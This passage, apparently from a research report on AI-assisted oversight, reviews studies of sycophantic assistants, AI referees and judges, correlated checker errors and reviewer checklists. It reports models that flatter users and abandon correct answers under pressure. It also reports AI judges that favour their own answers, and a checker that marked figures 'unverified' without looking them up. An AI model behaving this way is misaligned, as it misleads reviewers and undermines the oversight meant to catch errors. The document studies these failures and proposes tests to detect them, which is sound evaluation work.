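In a fifth group, where the chatbot had instructions to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule.

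The effect on confidence is clear, but the effect on discovery depends on which groups are compared. Discovery did not differ significantly between people shown sequences that fit their guess and people shown sequences that contradicted it. The large gap between the ordinary chatbot and random sequences came from an exploratory analysis. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who saw sequences that fit their guess. The task was abstract and took about five minutes, so it provides little evidence about how long an experienced auditor would hold on to a wrong theory. The results do suggest an easy precaution, which is to ask for a random sample of invoices before asking for examples of overcharging.

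### Tasks that resemble supervision

Debugging is fairly close to supervision, because both require a person to find faults in existing work. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 students new to machine learning two prediction models to debug, each with four planted errors. The students used a different chatbot for each model, one that validated their misconceptions and one that corrected them.

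Unhelpful overreliance made up 47.4% of interactions with the validating chatbot and 3% of those with the corrective one. Students also performed worse with the validating chatbot and were less likely to correct their misconceptions. But they rated the two chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. Including the question "Is the assistant just agreeing with me?" in a reviewer's checklist would probably not have helped these students much.

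The researchers made the two chatbots as different as they could. A separate model with access to the solutions identified each student's misconceptions and passed them to the chatbots, so the corrective one had information an ordinary assistant would lack. Two commercial assistants would probably differ less. Experienced engineers would also have fewer misconceptions for a chatbot to validate.

An assistant that checks work may also face objections from the person it has criticised. *When AI reviews science* (2026) simulated this with an AI referee for scientific papers. After the referee criticised a paper, the researchers sent it a confident rebuttal with no new evidence. The referee raised its score for 81% of the papers and lowered none, with an average increase of 0.53 points. Scores rose about as much for rejected papers as for the best ones. If an AI code checker behaved similarly,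 a programmer could get a warning withdrawn by insisting that the code was fine, and a manager who read only the final report would never see the warning.

### Personal advice and everyday conversation

The largest experiments on trust in sycophantic AI concern personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a personal dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot.

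In the live conversations, people who used the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than those who used the critical one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the first and third experiments, they reported 6% to 8% more trust in the sycophantic model's competence and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

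In one experiment, researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its endorsement influenced their judgement just as much. Labelling an assistant's output as AI-generated may therefore do little to protect a reviewer from its influence. People defending their own conduct may have more reason to welcome agreement than a claims officer judging a stranger's application. However, an officer who has already approved 20 similar claims might also want to hear that they were sound.

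Cheng and colleagues had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they couldn't tell whether endorsement raises trust or criticism lowers it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, offer some evidence that criticism lowers it. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions and with instructions to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions. In another, 198 people each used one version to get feedback on emails they had written.

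After the policy discussions, participants gave the objective version an average of 3.73 out of 5 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the uninstructed version, perhaps because it was already quite sycophantic.

When a scripted user repeatedly argued for a wrong or alternative answer to factual questions, the objective version's final accuracy was 81.9%, compared with 59.6% for the uninstructed version, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic one and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. Without this pressure, on a different set of questions, all four scored about 53% or 54%.

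Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they did not observe people choosing a less accurate answer. Their instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. Even so, an organisation that chooses an assistant from staff ratings in a pilot could reject the one that best resists wrong objections. The ratings also would not have revealed a difference in the finished work, because the quality of the emails did not differ significantly between versions.

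### When a challenge makes the answer worse

Suppose an assistant makes 100 two-choice judgements, such as whether an expense claim is valid, and gets 80 right. The reviewer asks "Are you sure?" after each one.

| | Assistant keeps its answer | Assistant changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first (80) | 50 remain right | 30 become wrong |
| Wrong at first (20) | 8 remain wrong | 12 become right |

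Accuracy falls from 80% to 62%. But if the organisation logs every changed answer as a successful human correction, the reviewer will look unusually vigilant, with 42 corrections, even though 30 of them introduced an error.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a formula for the change in accuracy:

Change = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Here a is the initial accuracy, c is the correction rate (the share of wrong answers that the model corrects) and k is the cave rate (the share of right answers that it abandons). In the example, the change in accuracy is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.375 = −0.18, a drop of 18 percentage points. Challenging every answer raises accuracy only if initial accuracy is below c ÷ (c + k), which is 61.5% here, because a more accurate assistant has more right answers to abandon.

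Challenging a model's answer can improve its accuracy if the model has room to reason before it answers again. Lee tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions and varied how long their replies could be. With a limit of 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8.4% of its right ones, and its accuracy did not change significantly. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43.2% and abandoned 13.6%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Larger models may behave differently, and so may models that are given reasons for the objection.

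Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, found that challenging models' answers made them less accurate. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Asking "Are you sure?" changed between 4% and 11% of their answers. When a scripted user asserted the opposite of the model's answer, the models switched from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%.

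The size of the harm is uncertain because Jittham's figures are inconsistent. Those two rates imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, but the paper reports an average fall of 6.3. Accuracy did fall for all six models in the reported results. The first prompt asked for a one-word answer, which may have left some models little room to reconsider properly, although two of them could reason before replying.

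Agreement with the user may not explain the whole fall either. In another condition, the user gave no opinion and only asked the models to list reasons for and against their answer before deciding again, yet average accuracy still fell from 60.4% to about 57%. Despite the paper's title, the tests used scripted follow-up messages to models that have since been superseded, not agents that use tools or carry out long tasks.

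### How developers and researchers test models

Most tests of sycophancy use a scripted user. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applies three common kinds. The first describes a user's background and views, asks a question with two possible answers and counts how often the model sides with the user. The second disputes the model's answer with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, from plain disagreement to a citation, and counts how often the model abandons a right answer. The third uses personal dilemmas, including pairs that describe the same conflict from opposite sides, to test whether the model sides with whoever is telling the story.

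Yang and colleagues used these tests to find out when sycophancy arises in three small open models. Before any training on human preferences, each model's score on every test was already at least 92% of its score afterwards. This counts against the common view that preference training is the main cause, at least in these models. So if a supplier says it has changed its preference data, that is weak evidence that it has solved the problem.

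A model's score can depend heavily on how the scripted user writes. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with incorrect statements 93% of the time when the prompt was casual, 5% when it was neutral and 2% when it addressed the model as an expert. A test written in formal language could therefore understate how often an assistant agrees with reviewers who write to it casually.

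Tests that count changed answers also miss cases where the model only sounds as if it has given way. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes models that apologise and agree that the user has a point without changing their claim. One of Lee's models opened 80% of its replies to a challenge with a concession, but abandoned only 19.7% of its right answers. A reviewer who reads the apology and skims the rest may believe the assistant has corrected an error that is still there.

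In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it agreed with users too much, which gave developers good reason to test for sycophancy. According to Bo and colleagues, OpenAI attributed the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. That August, Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) listed questions for AI companies, including which sycophancy metrics they use before releasing a model and whether they would publish those metrics.

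If a system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) gives a sycophancy score, an organisation needs to know what the score counts. A low rate of changed answers could mean the model rejects only wrong objections, or that it rejects correct ones too. The organisation should also check how the scripted user phrased the objections and whether the model could write a full reply.

Even a well-designed test of this kind has no reviewer who must make a decision. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) comes closer by giving a model flawed premises and unethical instructions from a manager. It points out that a human in the loop offers no protection if the AI accepts that person's mistakes. But it tests what the model recommends, not what a manager then approves. The experiments with human participants used number puzzles, students' debugging,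 policy chats, emails and personal conflicts, and none asked professional reviewers to accept or reject AI work for which they were responsible.

### When the reviewer is right

An assistant should sometimes give way, because reviewers are sometimes right. In the expense-claim example, the reviewer challenged every answer, so the challenges carried no information. Suppose the reviewer instead challenges only the answers that look wrong, which include 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones. If the assistant gives way at the same rates as before, it now corrects nine errors and introduces six, raising accuracy from 80% to 83%.

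An objection from a competent reviewer is evidence, so an assistant that never changed its answer in response would be ignoring useful information. If the reviewer and the assistant are each right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they are equally likely to be right when they disagree on a two-choice question.

If the assistant changed its answer because of the reviewer's view, a reviewer who treats the new answer as a second opinion is counting their own view twice. This is the mistake Batista and Griffiths's argument describes. Organisations can reduce the risk by getting the assistant's verdict before it receives the reviewer's opinion, and by keeping that first verdict on record with any later one. Reviewers can still write down their own answer first, as long as the assistant can't see it.

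*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes three conditions for calling a response sycophantic: the user gives a cue about what they think or want, the model shifts towards it, and the response gets worse as a result. By this definition, correcting an error after an objection isn't sycophancy. Researchers can check the third condition when they know the right answer, but a reviewer working on a live case usually doesn't know it.

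In live cases, the best way to judge a changed verdict is to ask whether the objection contained anything that could justify the change. "Clause 14 caps the fee at £2,000" gives the assistant something to check, and the reviewer can read the clause to see whether the new verdict is correct. If the assistant changes its verdict after "I think you're wrong", which gives it nothing to check, the reviewer learns very little about the contract.

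Attempts to make models less sycophantic can also make them less likely to correct their mistakes. Lee adjusted the internal workings of Qwen3-4B until it gave up none of its right answers, down from 6.1%, but the share of wrong answers it corrected fell from 13.8% to 1.5%. Telling the same model not to change its answer without a reason had no measurable effect. Naveed and Fain's objective instructions worked much better on GPT-5.4-mini, but their pressure test does not show whether the model would still accept a valid correction.

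### Submitting the same work with opposite opinions

Oversight frameworks, which mostly leave out sycophancy, could add a simple check: submit the same work twice with opposite reviewer opinions and count how often the verdict changes. An organisation could run it as follows:

1. Choose cases with known answers, including some with seeded errors.
2. Submit each case several times without an opinion, to see how much the verdict varies by chance.
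3. Submit it again in two new sessions, adding "I think this is fine" in one and "I think this contains a mistake" in the other. Keep everything else the same.
4. Count the cases in which the two verdicts differ, and compare the detection rate with and without each opinion.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a stricter version for moral judgements. It asks each question in three neutral ways, with five responses to each, and keeps the question only if at least four of every five responses give the same answer. It then adds a user opinion that contradicts that answer and labels the case sycophantic if at least four of five new responses adopt the user's opinion. In one case, the question was whether a customer was wrong not to tip when collecting food. The model answered "no" in 14 of 15 neutral responses, but "yes" in four of five after the user said the customer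 was wrong.

Keeping only stable cases makes it easier to attribute a change to the reviewer's opinion, but it also removes borderline cases, where that opinion may have the most influence. An organisation should therefore report borderline cases separately instead of discarding them.

Suppose an assistant checks 100 contracts in this way, and its verdict differs between the two opinions for 24 of them. The contract is the same both times, so one of the two verdicts must be wrong in each of those 24 cases. Counting these changes doesn't require an answer key, but 100 cases give only a rough estimate of the rate (the 95% confidence interval is about 16% to 34%), and some of the changes may be due to chance.

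Checking the assistant's verdicts against the answer key shows how much the changes matter for safety. Suppose 40 of the contracts contain seeded errors. If the assistant flags 32 of them when the reviewer gives no opinion, but only 22 when the reviewer first says "I think this is fine", its detection rate falls from 80% to 55%. The lower rate is the relevant one if reviewers usually say what they think before they ask. The number of changed verdicts is meaningful only alongside the detection rate, because an assistant that approved every contract would have no changed verdicts and would catch no errors.

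The opinions should use wording from reviewers' real messages, since casual and formal prompts can produce very different results. The check tests only the assistant. To learn whether reviewers notice when the assistant echoes them, the organisation would have to show them some of the changed verdicts and record how many they accept.

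## Tests of AI assistants that check other AI systems' work

A test of the assistant alone shows how many errors it can find, but not how many a reviewer will catch with its help. Testers need detection rates on comparable cases for the person alone, the assistant alone and the two together. In the earlier example with 1,000 outputs, these were 60%, 80% and 72%, so the pair did better than the person but worse than the assistant. Testers also need the false alarm rate for each, because if an assistant flags many sound outputs, someone still has to separate them from the faulty ones.

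Measuring the person and the assistant separately also shows how much combining their answers could improve accuracy. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, Anthropic's Sonnet model answered 65.3% of questions correctly, and unaided raters were right on another 12.7% that it got wrong. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%. The researchers tried automatic rules for choosing, such as taking the more confident answer. Across 260 configurations, even the best rule for each configuration scored an average of 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

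### Critics, debates and candidate answers

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared code reviews by people, by a model, and by people using a model's critique. The model was CriticGPT, which is related to GPT-4 and was trained to critique other models' answers. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT and tried to choose bugs that a critic model would sometimes miss. CriticGPT still caught many more of them than contractors did, though the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who started from a model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone, but reported fewer bugs that didn't exist.

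In that experiment, people helped mainly by removing false alarms. They kept or deleted the critic's comments more often than they added their own, which may be why a person and the critic together found few bugs that the critic had missed.

In debate, another proposed form of assistance, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. It works only if true arguments tend to persuade the person more than false ones. McAleese and colleagues note that earlier debate experiments mostly used multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories that the judges had not read, which is quite different from reviewing code or contracts.

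Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested a simpler method related to debate with 192 people and a 2023 version of GPT-4. The model had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew it was usually right. Half of them read its arguments for both possible answers before they talked to it. This made them more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, but not more accurate overall. Those were only a quarter of the questions, so a gain on them has little effect on the total. A supervisor may still value that gain if reading both arguments doesn't lead reviewers to reject too many right answers.

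In their other study, participants researched the model's answers online, and some also received research guidance from the same model. Both groups became more confident in its answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Many of these people would have received a "yes" on a checklist item about whether the reviewer looked for outside evidence.

Offering several answers doesn't help much if people can't recognise the right one. Shi and colleagues showed raters three candidates in random order, without the model's confidence. When the model's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who chose a candidate picked the right one only 11% of the time on a lie-detection dataset. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem with two candidates, on 122 questions where the AI's confidence was low. Participants adopted the AI's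 suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong.

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports more encouraging results. A small model answered maths exam questions correctly 46.1% of the time, and people who judged its answers were right 53.1% of the time. At the next stage, when they judged a critique, they were right 56.3% of the time. These gains are modest and come from a weak model. They also compare people with the AI's previous output instead of with unaided people doing the same job.

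According to Recchia and colleagues' summary of the meta-analysis of 106 studies mentioned earlier, a person and an AI working together usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the person, and did better than either alone when the person was better. The studies date from 2020 to 2023, but they are a reason not to assume that a stronger assistant makes the reviewer's contribution more useful.

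### What AI referees catch and miss

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail which faults an assistant finds in scientific peer review. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' human referees and the rest from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which could also open the papers' supplements and code.

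Between 82% and 86% of the AI referees' criticisms were correct, compared with 92% for the best human referee on each paper. But the AI referees' correct criticisms were more often significant, so 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% of the best human referee's.

The AI referees were good at laborious checks, such as testing statistical assumptions and comparing a paper's claims with its code. They were worse at judging what matters in a given field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that, according to the scientist who rated it, the laboratory normally keeps internal. Claude wrongly reported that a paper on air pollution had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction and gave an equation for it. A reviewer would have to check the paper to catch this error.

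Together, the three AI referees raised 59% of the human criticisms that met all three standards. This figure doesn't measure how many of the papers' faults they caught, because the human referees missed some too. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human referee had raised, and 82% of those were correct. The study didn't test human referees who had read the AI's criticisms, so it provides only two of the three measurements.

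A list of accurate criticisms can look thorough and still miss most of the valid criticisms that human reviewers made. On a benchmark that Kim and colleagues built from the same material, 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms met all three standards, but they covered only 27% of the human criticisms that also met them. When the researchers raised the limit from five criticisms per paper to 15, coverage rose to 42% with no loss of accuracy. The lower limit was evidently part of the reason the assistant had left out valid criticisms. Another AI scored this benchmark, so the exact figures are less reliable than the scientists' own ratings.

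### How much did the assistant check?

It is hard to tell from an assistant's approval how much evidence it looked at. Lijo (2026) controlled the amount of evidence directly in *Counting the Bandages*. Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted briefs that each contained nine figures: revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies in the quarter that ended on 30 June 2026. Lijo planted one wrong figure in some of the drafts, such as a number from the wrong period. A single model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then checked the drafts. Each lookup showed it one line of a company's official filing, and nine lookups were enough to check a whole brief.

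| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught (25 faulty drafts each) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

These figures are rough because each row covers only 25 drafts. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate with one lookup runs from about 15% to 54%. Still, the same model went from catching about a third of the errors to catching them all, so a detection rate means little unless the assistant has the same access to evidence in the evaluation as it has in use.

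When the model could choose how much to check, it checked less if Lijo told it that errors were rare. In one test, 12 of 40 drafts contained an error. When told the true rate of 30%, the model caught all 12. When told that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups for 29 of the drafts and missed nine of the 12 errors. Lijo then kept the false figure but added an instruction to treat such claims as unverified. The model still missed seven errors, and in 26 reviews it described the figure as unverified and then checked nothing. Someone who read those reviews without the log of lookups could have mistaken the caveat for a check.

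The model was following its instructions, which counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty. But organisations also tell assistants how reliable their inputs are, and a flattering description of the drafting model could have the same effect.

Lijo also uses a mathematical model to show why better drafts need not lead to fewer missed errors. Suppose that a checker who searches for V minutes has a probability of 1 − e^(−V/κ) of finding an error that is there, where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If a missed error costs c minutes and a repair costs R, the checker should stop when the chance that a draft still contains an error falls to:

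Stopping point = κ ÷ (c − R)

With κ = 5, c = 600 and R = 10, the stopping point is 0.85%. A checker who knows the true error rate misses errors in 0.85% of drafts, whether 30% or 3% were faulty to begin with, so starting with better drafts only saves time. If 30% are faulty but the checker believes 3% are, the share of drafts with a missed error rises to 8.5%.

The experiment supports the prediction about misplaced trust but not the prediction that effort adjusts smoothly, because Sonnet nearly always checked everything or nothing. Haiku made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, so Lijo could test detection only on planted errors.

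### Do checklists help AI judges?

An AI judge is a model that scores or ranks other models' outputs. Developers sometimes give judges a checklist of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a letter has about 250 words. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) used eight judges, including GPT-4o, to test six ways of generating these checklists. They ran each judge ten times without a checklist. In one arrangement, they then added the checklist only for cases where the judge's verdicts were inconsistent.

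When judges chose the better of two responses, this selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. Six of the eight judges performed worst without a checklist. When judges scored single responses from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any combination.

Checklists sometimes improve an AI judge's verdicts, but the gain depends on the judge and the task. In the scoring test, the human experts' scores were an unreliable benchmark because they agreed only loosely with one another. All the judges are now old, and the study measured their agreement with human preferences and ratings, not their ability to catch serious errors. An organisation considering a checklist for its assistant should test the same assistant with and without it on work containing deliberately planted errors.

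Giving different judges the same scoring guide also doesn't stop them from making the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with Jev, a more specialised type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, even when they could reason at greater length.

### Errors that checkers share

Shared mistakes weaken the case for adding a second assistant. Suppose two assistants each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 4%, or two of every 50. If the misses are correlated, the share that both miss is:

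Both miss = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

Here p is each assistant's miss rate and r is the correlation between their misses. If r is 0.56, both assistants will miss the same 13% of faults, or six or seven of every 50.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were correlated. The models chose the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated.

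The researchers convert the correlation into an effective number of independent judges:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For these three judges, the effective number of votes is 3 ÷ 2.12, or about 1.4. For ten judgements from five smaller open models, each prompted in two ways, it was about 3.5. The effective number measures the statistical information in the votes and does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. On a safety dataset of 300 pairs, the three frontier models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was only 68% accurate.

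Models from different suppliers may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Among the newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested, errors were about as correlated across developers (0.42) as between Google's Gemini models (0.40). Adding weaker open models made the group's errors more varied, but the mixed group's majority vote was slightly less accurate on the 400 pairs than that of the three frontier models alone.

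Pairing a model with a person is a more promising way to get checkers that make different mistakes than pairing two models. In Shi and colleagues' data, the errors of human raters working without AI help had a correlation of 0.41 with a model's errors, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's and Gemini's. But the raters' errors overlapped more with the model's when they had AI help, so assistance can reduce this advantage.

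### Judges that prefer their own answers

An organisation may use the same model to do the work and check it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge of medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Removing the scoring guide did not weaken the effect. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced it by only about 8%, so hiding the names offers little protection. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) also cites evidence that judges favour models from their own family, so a larger model from the same developer may not be neutral either.

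Researchers disagree about how much of this is favouritism. A judge that got a hard question wrong may approve its own wrong answer only because it doesn't know the right one. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) separates the two explanations by testing how often the judge also votes for another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks its own wrong answer 40% of the time and the other model's 36% of the time, only the four-point difference suggests self-preference. Across reproductions of four well-known papers, uncertainty about the right answer accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured effect.

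The medical study adjusted for the order of the answers and for how generously each judge scored, but neither adjustment separates favouritism from difficulty with hard questions. Either could let a wrong answer through, but the choice of remedy depends on which is responsible. A second model of similar ability should help against favouritism but may find a hard question just as difficult.

### When a model change looks like an improvement

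Suppose that after an update, the assistant in the 1,000-output example flags only 20 of the 50 faults, and the reviewer, who is as careful as before, catches 18 of those. The table compares this with the earlier arrangements and with a case in which the assistant stays the same but the AI it checks makes half as many errors. The figures assume that the assistant flags no sound outputs and the reviewer overrides none.

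| | Reviewer alone | Original assistant | After the assistant's update | Original assistant, better AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 50 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Flagged | – | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Caught by the reviewer | 30 | 36 | 18 | 18 |
| Faults that pass | 20 | 14 | 32 | 7 |
| Override rate | 3.0% | 3.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

After the update, 32 faults get through review, compared with 20 when the reviewer works alone, so the arrangement fails the comparison test. But the override rate has halved, so a manager looking at the dashboard could conclude that the AI's work has improved. The dashboard would show the same flags and overrides if only seven faults were getting through.

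An evaluation must therefore include outputs that the assistant did not flag, because 30 of the 32 missed faults are among them. A random sample of 100 unflagged outputs would contain about three faults after the update and one before it, so a single sample might not reveal the change. It is more efficient to plant errors in the work before the assistant sees it. Testing each version on about 23 planted errors would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 40% in the share that the assistant flags. This part of the test takes none of the reviewer's time.

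It takes far more evidence to justify leaving unflagged outputs unread. Under the standard rule, which Lijo gives, an auditor must check about 3 ÷ q cases and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q. For a limit of 0.5%, that is about 600 cases.

The evaluation also needs to test reviewers without the assistant. Otherwise, the organisation might learn that 32 faults pass instead of 14, but not whether to switch the assistant off. If the reviewer can read all 1,000 outputs, switching it off reduces the number of faults that pass from 32 to 20. If the reviewer has time for only 200, as in the earlier variation, 44 faults pass without the assistant, so even the worse version is better than none. The unassisted reviewers must therefore work under the time limits they would have in practice.

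Finally, the organisation has to repeat the test after each model change. *READY or Not* recommends reporting results for a specific combination of people and AI instead of certifying the AI alone, and a new model makes a new combination. A change to the AI doing the work also calls for a retest, because the new version may make errors that the assistant is bad at finding. The organisation would also need to update the entries about the assistant's failure modes in Gaube and colleagues' template. Rerunning stored seeded errors through the assistant is an easy first step, but it can't replace a test that includes reviewers, because a new version of the assistant might flag the same faults but describe them so mildly that reviewers dismiss more of them.

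## Trials of whether checklists change what reviewers do

A better assistant changes what reviewers see, while a checklist is meant to change what they do with it. Finding out whether a checklist works requires a trial that compares reviewers with and without one.

### A checklist for radiographers who use AI

McLaughlin, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested a reviewer's checklist alongside AI in *An evaluation of a checklist in musculoskeletal radiographic image interpretation*. Fourteen radiographers, with 20 years' experience on average, read five X-ray examinations of bones and joints. Each examination came with a heatmap of where an AI model had focused. The radiographers typed a diagnosis and rated their confidence, then received the checklist and read the same five examinations again with the same AI output. The checklist prompted them to search the whole image, including soft tissues,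 joints and normal variants that can look like injuries, and included a section on the AI.

According to the individual scores in the paper, the radiographers got 51 of 70 diagnoses right before they had the checklist and 47 with it. Three got worse and none improved. The difference was not statistically significant. If gains and losses were equally likely, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of harm.

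Average confidence rose only from 67 to 68 out of 100, but individual changes were larger. Confidence rose by 8 to 18 points for six radiographers and fell by 2 to 16 points for another six. All three whose diagnoses got worse also became less confident, which fits McLaughlin and colleagues' suggestion that the checklist made some people doubt correct diagnoses.

The study can't show that the checklist caused any of these changes, because a second look alone can change people's minds and no group read the images twice without the checklist. Reusing the same images may also have hidden a benefit of the checklist, since the radiographers had already committed to an answer.

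For AI supervision, the biggest limitation is that the researchers used only five examinations, all of which the AI had got right. On a wider set of clinical images, it had been right only 57.1% of the time. Participants saw no wrong outputs they could accept, so the study couldn't test whether the checklist prevents overreliance. One participant still complained about the AI's errors. Eleven of the 14 said the AI had not influenced their reading, and eleven thought the AI section of the checklist most needed improvement.

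A more informative trial would give the checklist to a randomly chosen half of the radiographers, ask the rest to take a second look without it, and include examinations that the AI had misread. It would also need many more cases, because with five, a single diagnosis changes a radiographer's score by 20 percentage points.

### Completing a checklist and following it

Reviewers can complete a checklist without doing the checks it lists. Ticking "I compared the summary with its source" takes a second, while making the comparison takes perhaps ten minutes.

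The best-known evidence on this difference comes from surgery. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) covered about 7,700 patients in eight hospitals around the world, before and after surgical teams started using a 19-item checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and complications from 11% to 7%. The share of patients for whom teams took all six of the safety steps recorded in the study, such as confirming the patient's identity aloud, rose from 34% to 57%. Teams' behaviour changed, but they still left out at least one step for more than two in five patients.

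*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) found no comparable benefit. It compared more than 100,000 operations performed before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with a similar number performed afterwards. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The hospitals reported high compliance, but the study used administrative records and did not observe operations. In an accompanying editorial, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the teams had probably not really used the checklist, because ticking the boxes does not reduce complications unless people also take the actions on the list.

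Leape's explanation is plausible, but the two studies don't prove it. Ontario's hospitals already had a much lower death rate, so a checklist had less room to help. Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use a checklist, so something else that changed over the same period could explain the improvement in the eight hospitals. Surgical teams may also have been more careful because researchers were watching.

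Doctors can also fail to act on a form that somebody else has completed properly. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors* (Abimanyi-Ochom, Bohingamu Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 26 studies of attempts to reduce diagnostic errors among real patients. In one randomised trial, 190 emergency patients were eligible to answer a mental health questionnaire, and only one group's doctors received the results. The questionnaires often indicated a psychiatric condition, but the doctors rarely diagnosed or treated one. Another randomised trial, with 78 participants, compared computer reminders to screen for mood disorders with a paper checklist in the patient's file. Clinicians followed the guideline more often with the reminders. So how and when a prompt reaches people may matter, as well as what it contains.

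A trial of a checklist for AI supervision should separately record which steps reviewers tick, which they carry out and how many errors they catch. Suppose reviewers tick "compared with the source" for all 200 AI summaries, but the logs show that they opened the source for only 60. The completion rate is 100%, but the reviewers followed the step at most 30% of the time. If they still miss half the seeded errors in those 60 cases, the step may be weak. If they catch nearly all of them, the step works and the problem is that reviewers often skip it.

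### Diagnostic checklists that helped and harmed

Even people who use a checklist as intended may do no better if it lists the wrong things. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) showed this in a randomised experiment with 90 medical students in Berlin. Each student diagnosed six simulated patients with shortness of breath, and could order up to 30 tests per patient.

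A control group of students gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down every diagnosis they considered and rank them. A third group got the same instruction and a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the correct one for half of their cases.

| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Average time per case | Average confidence (10–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checklist or prompt | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
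| Prompt to write and rank diagnoses | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| List that included the right diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| List that left it out | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

After adjusting for case difficulty, a list with the right diagnosis raised accuracy by 23 percentage points over the control group (95% confidence interval 11 to 34). A list that omitted it changed accuracy by −3 points (−15 to 9), so the experiment does not establish that incomplete lists make diagnoses worse. Students with an incomplete list spent 81 seconds longer on each case than the control group and were about ten points more confident, but were no more accurate. They were overconfident even though the researchers had warned them that the right diagnosis might be missing.

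The lists seem to have worked by reminding students of an answer they might not have thought of. When the list contained the right diagnosis, students considered it 89% of the time, compared with 69% for students who had only the prompt. The lists did not lead students to order more tests or more relevant ones.

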